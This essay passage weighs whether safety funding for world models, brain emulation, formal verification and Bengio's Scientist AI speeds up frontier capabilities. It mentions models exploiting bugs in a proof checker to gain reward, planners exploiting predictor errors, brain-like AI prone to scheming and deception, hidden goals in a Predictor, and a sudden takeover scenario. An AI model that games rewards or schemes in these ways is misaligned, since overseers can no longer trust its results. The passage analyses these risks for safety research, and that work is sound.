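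The company therefore has reason to sell its encoder and predictor to anyone who finds them useful, including language-model developers. It also uses open datasets and public competitions to encourage outsiders to work on JEPA. A donor who gave $5 million for better encoders would add about 0.5% to what AMI Labs raised in that one round, and Google DeepMind and others are also spending on the field. The donation would probably make little difference to when good world models arrive, and any difference would come from improving encoders, the part that developers can most easily take without the guardrails. An exceptional researcher might speed up progress more than the money would, so they have more reason to be careful about working on encoders.

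Someone motivated by safety could add more by working on the cost module. Customers will pay for a robot that doesn't hit their workers, so companies already have a reason to solve that problem. They have less reason to find out whether a planner exploits errors in its predictor, or whether a guardrail still works after the encoder has learned something new. A researcher could test both in a simulator by searching for plans that the cost module rates as safe but that cause harm.

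Researchers may also be able to build some of the safety into the useful part. If they trained an encoder to represent dangers to people clearly, using LeCun's method of predicting chosen facts, a company that borrowed the encoder would get that information too. The company could still ignore it, but adding a guardrail would be easier. Funders could make this training a condition of paying for an encoder, and ask the researchers to show that a simple guardrail still works after someone has connected the encoder to a language model.

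## Brain-like learning and brain emulation: what half-finished research yields

World-model researchers gave language-model developers a component that already worked, but brain researchers could give AI developers something useful long before reaching their own goal. Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2014 about whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into software.

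### Bostrom's spill-over argument

In The Conversation, Bostrom described how researchers might make such a copy. They would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, add a model of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a supercomputer. A good enough copy would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality.

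Bostrom expected research on brain emulation to produce worse things before it produced a faithful copy. One was a cruder copy, which would be a distorted, roughly human mind. Even before that, he wrote, the work "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. Neuromorphic AI needs only some principles of how brains work, and engineers can fill the gaps with ordinary software, whereas an emulation needs the details that make one person different from another.

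He considered neuromorphic AI undesirable because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. According to LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, it also lacks the advantages of the two other routes. A good emulation would inherit human values, and AI designed from scratch might be clean enough for someone to prove how it will behave.

According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he found the overall effect of speeding up emulation unclear. He thought emulation would probably make the first arrival of human-level machines safer, but AI with a better design than the brain would probably follow, so humanity would face a second dangerous transition. Emulated people might handle that transition better than living ones, because they could think faster and would be less outmatched by the new AI. He also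 warned that a copy accurate enough to do a job might not be accurate enough to keep the original person's values.

Grace lists the beliefs that would favour promoting emulation. One is pessimism about whether people can solve the control problem, which is how to keep a superintelligent system safe. Another is that emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, since promoting emulation can change which comes first only if the two are close. Being less worried about neuromorphic AI and about a second transition also favours promoting emulation.

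Suppose AI designed from scratch has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, neuromorphic AI 60%, and the arrival of emulations 10%, and that emulated researchers would cut the risk of the later transition to AI from 40% to 25%. The emulation route then has a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or 32.5%, which is lower than the 40% risk of building AI from scratch. If the project has a chance q of producing neuromorphic AI instead, the risk becomes 0.6q + 0.325(1 − q), which exceeds 40% once q passes about 27%. If emulated researchers are no better than living ones at controlling AI, the emulation route has a risk of 46% even if the project never produces neuromorphic AI, because it adds one transition without making the other safer.

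The answer changes if AI is harder to control. If the risks were 80% for AI designed from scratch and 90% for neuromorphic AI, and emulated researchers could lower the later transition's risk to 50%, pushing for emulation would be worthwhile unless q exceeded about 71%.

### Arguments for emulation first

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted much of this argument but still preferred emulation. He drew safety as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, because it is messier and harder to give chosen values. It becomes much safer once it is close enough to a real brain to already have human values. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the curve, so a project that stops halfway to emulation leaves the world worse off than if it had never started.

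Eth thought emulated people could make the second transition safer. Societies could choose ethical and intelligent people to copy, psychologists could screen the copies, and the copies might think 1,000 times faster than living researchers. He conceded that this might fail if employers copied whoever was most profitable. He also said his whole argument held only if speeding up emulation did not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

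To meet that condition, he proposed working on nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that would record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain. He thought emulation probably needs them and neuromorphic AI may not. Suppose neuromorphic AI is 30 years away and emulation 32. If probes bring emulation forward by five years and neuromorphic AI by two, emulation comes first. But if they bring neuromorphic AI forward by four years, it still comes first, just sooner.

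Language models have since made the timing much harder. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) notes that many people had come to expect advanced AI sooner, and that some were asking whether researchers could speed up emulation significantly. It also mentions that participants in past discussions never agreed on an older concern, that the neuroscience needed for emulation might make AI more capable without making it safer.

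In May 2014, OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm cell by cell, was running a small public fundraising campaign. In *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a LessWrong member who had pledged $250 asked whether to give more. The reason for giving came from the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued for advancing cell modelling, ideally instead of making computers faster.

The project's coordinator replied that someone would probably do this work eventually, and that public funding would keep the results open instead of leaving them under the private control of a few. Open results address the worry about concentrated power, but they are also easier for a builder of neuromorphic AI to use. A critic of the spill-over worry argued that cell simulation would lead to gradual change rather than sudden superintelligence, and that starting early meant starting on weaker computers.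 The donor wasn't reassured, because a technology that is hard to control can still become dangerous gradually. Another participant thought the question was so hard that donors should give to something with clearer benefits.

The project then made little progress. In 2015 OpenWorm's coordinator told CNN that it was only 20 to 30% of the way there. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a later review of worm simulation after ten years, found that neither OpenWorm nor a similar project had produced a simulation that behaved like a worm. This is weak evidence against Bostrom's argument, since a project that stalls early produces little that could spill over into other research.

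### The learning part and the steering part

Bostrom and Eth mostly treat neuroscience as one body of knowledge. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks the effect of neuroscience research on AI safety depends on which part of the brain it explains. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain is two interacting systems.

More than 90% of the brain belongs to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum. It starts with no useful knowledge and learns from experience, much as an artificial neural network does. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Its evolved circuits supply innate drives such as hunger and, in Byrnes's view, the social instincts behind compassion.

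Suppose a child shares a toy and her friend smiles. The steering part responds to the smile with a reward signal, and the learning part becomes more likely to make plans that lead to smiles. A standard formula for this kind of learning is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the child acts and s′ the situation afterwards. V is the learner's estimate of future reward, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and r is the reward it has just received. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the learner raises its estimate. The formula works whatever the reward is for, so if r rises with a bank balance instead of a friend's smile, the same learner will pursue money just as skilfully.

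Capabilities developers want the learning part because it could make a machine good at almost anything. Safety depends on the part that computes the reward, r. As with LeCun's guardrails, the two parts are easy to separate, but this learner needs a reward, so a developer who takes only the learning part has to supply one. A developer who doesn't know how to specify compassion will probably use something easier to measure, such as profit or a test score.

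The order of discovery therefore matters. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes says he would like researchers to work out the steering part first and the learning part much later. Safety researchers would then know how to build social instincts before anyone had a powerful brain-like learner to put them in. If the learning part came first, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of human-level intelligence without knowing how to make them compassionate.

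Researchers are working in the opposite order. Byrnes says that almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex and other learning regions. They study how reward signals change what the brain has learned, but pay little attention to how the brain computes those signals. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand, because its structure is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits.

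He sees a similar imbalance in AI, and guesses, without giving a calculation, that perhaps 1,000 times more money and effort goes into making reinforcement-learning agents powerful than into making them safe. If that's roughly right, and the world spends $1 billion a year on making such agents powerful, it spends about $1 million on making them safe. Another $1 million would double safety spending but increase capabilities spending by only 0.1%.

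Byrnes made the guess in reply to a reader who hoped that fairly harmless language models would do the missing safety work. He answered that capable people could do that work now but are overwhelmingly uninterested, and that he saw no reason for this to change if language models did the research. Making research easier would help people who already want to do safety work, but it would also help everyone else.

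Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, may be an exception to the usual spill-over. Byrnes argues that most connections in the cortex record what one animal has learned and reveal little about how it learned. The wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is much closer to the built-in design. A better map would therefore help researchers understand the steering part much more than the learning part, even if its makers were aiming for emulation.

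He still expects brain-like AI to arrive before emulation. A wiring map leaves out gene activity, chemical signals that spread between cells, and much else. Nobody can simulate all of it, so researchers have to work out which details matter, which would teach them enough to build brain-like AI. This is a more specific reason for the spill-over Bostrom predicted.

Understanding the steering part wouldn't guarantee safety either. Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* distinguishes AI that people control from AI with social instincts, and Bostrom doubted that human nature was a good model. But a funder can at least ask a brain project which part it expects to explain, and whether its results would help someone build a learner they don't know how to steer.

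### Why the second frontier could be worse

Unlike most supporters of the bet, Byrnes expects the alternative to be more dangerous than language models. In 2025 he defended a version of "foom and doom", the old fear that a small team's AI will suddenly become superintelligent and wipe out humanity. He expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like paradigm that nobody has found yet, not from language models.

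Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. The plan for the brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and humans used the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah to invent computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and he thinks their developers are making up for the lack with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

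Byrnes guesses that someone could train a human-level system under the new paradigm on about one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the computing that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once the paradigm produced anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away, and would arrive within about two years. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could then train one, governments could not control it by watching a few large data centres, and there would be little time to learn from weaker versions. He also expects such systems to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models.

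This makes the search for alternatives dangerous in itself. Byrnes says nearly everyone he can think of who is working on a more powerful successor to language models describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He considers them sincere but mistaken. Donors worried about language models may find these proposals especially attractive, and should ask where the new system's motives would come from.

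Byrnes's estimates rest on his own reading of neuroscience. He answers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful paradigm by arguing that simple ideas can take a long time to find. One of his examples is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework. He also predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools while people discover the next paradigm. If language models instead speed up that discovery, there will be less time to learn how to steer the new paradigm.

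### The dispute over hybrids

Ryan Greenblatt doubted that Demski's safer alternative could compete, and he also doubts that Byrnes's dangerous paradigm would appear so suddenly. He argues that its inventors will have a weak version before a strong one, and that people may combine the weak version with language models. Progress would then be more continuous, though it could still speed up a lot. He also expects the paradigm to become useful first on very large computing clusters, and expects someone to use such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

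Another participant supported him by arguing that evolution works through small changes, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful on their own. Developers might then be able to borrow them one at a time. Someone else compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines, but a person who takes a modern one apart and copies the pieces may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

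Byrnes thinks the cortex is that last piece. He says the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or methods that developers already use wherever they help, such as learning from reward and learning by prediction.

Byrnes also doubts that brain-like learning would combine well with imitation, which he considers the source of almost all of a language model's power. For example, if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat his words in similar situations would probably make it harder for her to learn. He therefore expects a hybrid that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse.

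Greenblatt replied that developers only have to find some way to use human data. People learn from examples too, and he thinks a modified brain-like algorithm would do better if it could also learn from as much good text as a language model does.

They also disagree about an analogy with the board game Go. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors, which played far better. Greenblatt noted that, on this comparison, language models would automate a large share of human work before the new paradigm arrived. The original AlphaGo also began by imitating human games, so it combined imitation with learning from reward.

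Researchers added JEPA to language models while JEPA was still immature, which gives Greenblatt some support. But those experiments don't show whether an incomplete copy of the cortex's algorithm would be useful.

For a funder, the dispute is mainly about how much warning they would get. If Greenblatt is right, partial results about the learning part will probably be absorbed into language models, and funders will see those models improve. If Byrnes is right, partial results will seem useless until someone completes the algorithm, and the second frontier will then overtake the first within a couple of years. Research on the learning part could increase the danger in either case, but if Byrnes is right, its funders might not notice in time to stop.

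### Brain-inspired methods in language models

Continual learning is a good test of whether developers are borrowing from the brain. A brain changes its connections as it learns, whereas a language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed between updates. The model keeps track of recent work by storing notes or rereading earlier text.

Google researchers have tried to change this. At the end of 2024 they introduced Titans, a language-model design with a memory module that keeps learning while the model is in use. It stores surprising information more strongly, an idea they took from human memory. In November 2025 a Google team presented Hope, an extension of Titans whose parts learn at different speeds, which the team compared to brain processes running at different rates. The experiments used models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems.

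The hybrids Greenblatt predicts already exist as experiments, but there is much less evidence of them in leading products. Anthropic's outline of how it trained Claude Mythos 5 describes the usual pre-training and post-training. Some neuroscientists still count continual learning among the main abilities AI lacks. Companies may be using hybrid methods privately, though. When Byrnes asked for a list of recent improvements to language-model algorithms, Greenblatt told him that much of it was proprietary.

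Titans and Hope borrow from the learning part of the brain. They change how a model remembers and adapts, but they don't give it compassion or any other innate drive. If developers adopted these methods widely, safety testing would also become less reliable. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Developers would have to keep testing such a model after release.

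## Formal methods: which tools were taken up and which were not

Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a precise specification. They are meant to give stronger assurance than testing, which can miss a failure that appears only after release. Some researchers want AI systems to act only when such a proof exists. Language-model developers have already adopted proof-checking software, but they use it to make their models better at mathematics and programming.

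### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed surrounding an AI system with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world (engineers may write it by hand instead of training it);
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

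Suppose an AI system has designed a heating controller, and the specification requires the room to stay between 18 and 22 degrees. The controller turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. According to the world model, the temperature rises by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees a minute with the heater on and falls by 0.1 to 0.5 degrees a minute with it off. The verifier checks two cases. A room between 18 and 20 degrees will be between 18.1 and 20.5 a minute later, and a room between 20 and 22 will be between 19.5 and 21.9. Both ranges are inside the limits, so a room that starts within the limits always stays within them. The verifier can show this without anyone understanding how the AI came up with the design.

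The proof no longer applies if the world model is wrong, for example because someone opens a window in January. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of error is one in 10,000 each minute, this lower bound is 87% for a day and 36% for a week.

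Specifications are much harder to write outside engineering, as are LeCun's guardrail costs. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what people do with advice. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit.

The scheme works with any kind of AI inside it, including a language model, so it could make language models safer without replacing them. But a developer can remove the verifier's veto and keep the model.

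### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to build something like this. ARIA originally described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. One part of the programme would build the language and software for models, specifications and proofs. A second would do the machine learning, for which ARIA (2025) planned to give £18 million to a single organisation. A third would try out the results in real industries.

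ARIA cancelled the grant for a dedicated team before choosing a recipient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because many of the abilities it was supposed to develop would probably arrive soon "by default".

The programme's director is now Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to software tools. The original plan aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the revised plan aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

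ARIA now relies on frontier developers for the machine learning, and it expects to help them in return. Dalrymple said that these companies are eager for difficult new tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA would release its tools openly so they could "advance formal reasoning capabilities". He called this a win for both sides, since models better at proofs would also make the tools more valuable. A funder should still count this intended boost to frontier models as a capabilities externality.

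### How a proof checker trains a language model

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously accepted results.

Proof checking is a good source of reward for reinforcement learning. Human graders are slow, and a model can learn to please them. Automatic tests are faster, but a model can learn to pass them without doing the job. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, for example, a program that just stores the three answers will pass. A proof has to cover every possible list. The specification still has to be right. If it requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

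Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company trained AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the reinforcement-learning method behind its chess and Go programs. With a very easy problem, "show that the sum of two even numbers is even", the loop would go like this:

1. A version of the language model Gemini translates the problem into Lean. The statement becomes "for all whole numbers a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even".
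2. AlphaProof's language model suggests steps, and a search program tries combinations of them. One suggestion might be to write a as 2m and b as 2n.
3. Lean checks the steps. Since a + b = 2(m + n), the proof works and Lean accepts it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to suggest steps like the ones that worked.
5. The improved model attempts harder problems.

Google DeepMind translated about a million problems in this way. Even a bad translation can be useful for training. If Gemini leaves out the condition that a and b are even, the statement is false, but AlphaProof can learn from disproving it with a = 1 and b = 2.

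At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

Google DeepMind could use a verifier to improve an AI model without using one to decide what the AI model may do. The improvement loop doesn't need a model of the outside world or a specification of what is safe.

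### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Two years later, language-model agents could write proofs on a far larger scale. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working for years on a version that a computer could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote such a version in 11 days, largely on its own. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 13 million lines of Lean.

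The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that arranges a project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, so that many agents can work on different branches at once (DAPLab, 2026). Members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped build the platform. Because Lean has checked each proof, an agent can build on another agent's theorem without trusting that agent, which makes the proof checker useful after training too.

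Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had £1 million and five years for his own project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and he promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that he compiled Claude's proof and that it checks out. He says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from it about the theorem, which hardly anyone doubted. He is excited because it shows that AI could soon formalise new research as it appears and find arguments with missing steps.

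Claude had improved quickly. When its coding agent was new, the formal-methods company Galois tested it and found it surprisingly good at such proofs, but the expert running the test still had to act as its "project manager" (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*).

Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus short proof of the theorem because of a flaw in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anyone who uses Lean to compute rewards in training has to watch for such flaws, because a model that found one would be rewarded for exploiting it.

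### What safety researchers added

Mathematicians and software engineers developed proof checkers for their own purposes. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) recounts how researchers used a proof checker to verify the Kepler conjecture that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Engineers have used them on compilers, operating systems and cryptographic software. Google DeepMind said AlphaProof would have been impossible without the contributors to the proof checker Lean and to Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics.

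In May 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described a training loop very similar to AlphaProof's, based on a 2020 proposal by co-author Christian Szegedy. Their paper is unlikely to have prompted AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced only two months later.

As a precaution, they also suggested building an AI that learned only mathematics and computer science and could interact only with a proof checker. It would know little about the outside world and have few ways to affect it. The Fermat proof came from Claude, a family of general-purpose models. Training against a checker, the useful part of the suggestion, works without these restrictions.

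Safety researchers seem to have added little to the proof checkers, but they may add more through the tools they build around them. Ammann points out that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to focus on whether the specifications and assumptions are right. ARIA is paying for tools that help people write and audit both, a job the Lean checker cannot do.

### Logical induction, a theory that developers did not use

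The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, produced a formal theory that received a very different response. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

Someone who has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π could sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

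Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose a share in "this digit of π is a 7" costs 30 cents for each of 1,000 digits that nobody can easily predict. A trader who sells one share for each digit collects $300 and pays out about $100. If the price stayed at 30 cents, the trader could keep making money forever. A logical inductor is a market in which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its prices for these shares must therefore approach 10 cents.

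The algorithm combines more and more traders into one fund, giving each a limited budget. On day n it searches for prices at which the fund can gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The fund's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the fund could too, so no trader can.

Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It tries possible sets of prices one at a time until it finds one that works, which would take far too long in practice. Users also can't know when to trust the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate how long the price of each provable statement will take to get close to $1. Such a program would let anyone determine whether a statement was provable by waiting that long and checking its price, and no general method can do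 that.

In 2018 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and that it wasn't meant for them to use. Its purpose was to make researchers less confused about how reasoning works. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private.

Lean gave developers working software with a large library of examples. It also checked whether each proof was correct, and a training program could use the result as a reward. Developers could measure their progress by counting solved olympiad problems or theorems from a well-known list of 100. Logical induction offered no practical program, and its guarantees apply in the limit, so developers had no obvious score to improve with it.

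Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. But if someone found a fast approximation to logical induction that could guess which statements were provable, AlphaProof's successors could use it to decide which steps to try first, and would solve more problems in the same time. Developers would then have good reason to adopt it. Soares made a similar point about probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the development of programs that can. A funder could ask which benchmark score would rise if a frontier developer had the result tomorrow. If none would, developers are unlikely to adopt it soon, though they could still do so later.

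### Whether cheaper verification helps safety

Absorption has an unusual benefit here, because a model that is good at proofs can help secure the world's software. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much expert work that they were rarely practical for large systems. If AI does the work, they could become routine. ARIA's first target may be a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

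Users wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a proof, however hard the proof was to find. People could inspect that code and the specification, and let an untrustworthy model write the software and the proof.

But the skills needed to prove a program secure can also help an attacker. An attempted proof may fail because some input breaks the program, and that input may be the start of an attack. An attacker can use a better model as soon as it is available, while a water company has to write specifications, replace old programs and test the new ones. Suppose the company has 200 programs that outsiders can reach, and the cost of verifying each falls from £1 million to £10,000. The total cost falls from £200 million to £2 million, so the company might do the work, but when it is halfway through,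 an attacker still has 100 unverified programs to try.

Verified software also does little to stop an AI agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A perfect firewall lets through an employee's agent with a valid password, even if the agent is about to delete the company's records. Preventing that would require the specifications of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues found so difficult, and developers have less reason to adopt those than any other part of the proposal.

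It is probably still better for developers to absorb proof checkers than JEPA or a brain-like learning algorithm, because defenders can use proof checkers directly and safety funders did little to speed up their use in training. A funder who wants to improve the balance could pay for specifications and for installing verified software in places that can't afford it. Paying for more proof problems to train models on would mostly help frontier developers, who already have strong reasons to make their own.

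## Scientist AI: a safer design built from language-model parts

The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed needs a mathematical definition of harm. Yoshua Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can write one for matters involving people and society. Scientist AI would instead work from a description of harm in ordinary language and estimate how likely that harm is. An ambiguous description should make the estimate less certain, and the system would then usually refuse the request.

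### How it answers a question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system with two parts. One comes up with theories that could explain its data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls these parts the generator and the estimator. The July 2026 safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues), calls the trained system that produces the probabilities the Predictor.

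Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The system would work like this:

1. The generator suggests something that could affect the answer, such as "the patient has kidney disease".
2. The estimator puts the probability of kidney disease at 30%. It also estimates that the drug has a 40% chance of working if the patient has the disease and an 80% chance otherwise.
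3. The system combines these into an answer of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 68%.

The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator should give absurd suggestions a probability near zero. The estimator checks suggestions much as Lean does for AlphaProof, but Lean applies fixed rules and the estimator is a neural network that can be wrong.

The target of training is

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

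Q is the Predictor's probability that statement y is true in context x. P is the probability an ideal reasoner would give after seeing all the training data, D. This reasoner starts with a preference for simple theories and gives more weight to those that explain the data well. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if nothing except the target P shapes its answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the training too short.

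### Separating claims from facts

LawZero's first step, which it calls contextualisation, would use software to rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what and when, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". Only direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would appear as plain facts.

The Predictor could then weigh a claim by its source. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new pill cures colds. If the pill works, there is a 90% chance that its seller will say so, but if it doesn't, there is still an 80% chance that the seller will say it does. The seller's claim therefore raises the chance that the pill works only to 11%. A careful trial might have an 80% chance of reporting success if the pill works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A reported success would then raise the chance from 10% to 64%.

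Bengio also expects contextualisation to stop the Predictor from picking up human motives. The Predictor would treat a story in which someone lies to stay alive as evidence about that person, not as an example to imitate.

Most areas people care about have few verified facts to learn from. So whenever the system explains why someone claimed X, the generator must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and the Predictor must assign a probability to X itself. Bengio hopes the Predictor will learn the form of a factual statement from mathematics and programs, then use it for psychology or politics. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said he could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that a failure would show up as uncertainty, with probabilities far from 0 and 1.

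But the Predictor could also learn to read "X is true" as "most experts say X", and confidently answer the wrong question. In the safety case, Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor learns the correct reading, but say that researchers still need to test this assumption.

### Ignoring the effects of an answer

A forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose customers buy more when they expect a shortage, so that announcing a shortage probability of q makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.6q. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A forecast of 90% is too high, because it makes the real probability 74%.

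Suppose a company scores each forecast by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0, and keeps the version with the lowest average score. The correct forecast averages 0.25, but the 90% forecast averages about 0.22. The company would keep the version that causes more shortages, because the panic makes the outcome easier to predict.

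Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a requirement they call consequence invariance. Training may not reward, rank or select a Predictor based on what happens after someone uses its answers. This excludes both reinforcement learning from real-world results and choosing the version with the best record after release. Developers may still include later events as ordinary records in the data for a new training run. The Predictor may also answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers.

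Separate software called the scaffold would select which forecast to release. It would get a prediction of what would happen if each possible forecast were announced, then release one that would still be correct after the announcement, which is 50% in this example. If several forecasts would come true, as when an AI's announcement decides an election, the scaffold would select one using a written rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these what-if predictions accurately remains an open problem.

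The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the system releases an answer and if it doesn't. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

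### The safety result and its limits

The main theorem in the safety case limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit even with the guardrail on. In simplified notation, the result is

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group Predictors with random initial settings by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.1%.

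They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot severely damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only to show the scale, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

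But the errors could easily have a common cause. A Predictor that mistakes flattery for kindness might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the chance would be closer to that of a single mistake. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misreading could be dangerous, but argue that it would usually contradict other things the Predictor has learned, and that training penalises such contradictions.

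They expect C to be small because consequence invariance removes any direct reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors. But the theorem assumes a limit on C without proving one, and nobody can calculate C or R directly. Random sampling is unlikely to determine R, because a network with random settings almost never answers as well as a trained one, so researchers would find almost no examples in the groups that matter most.

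Even a Predictor that matched the ideal reasoner might not be safe. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and many acceptable answers could together cause serious harm, so developers would have to show separately that the total risk stays low.

The theorem covers only hidden goals that arise in the Predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through specially written questions, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of one. They also acknowledge that the network might contain information that never appears in its explanations.

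### From oracle to agent

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues mainly wanted an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It would help scientists with research, including the safe design of more powerful AI. They proposed the guardrail as a precaution in case companies built agents despite the risks. In the short term, researchers could make one by fine-tuning an existing frontier model.

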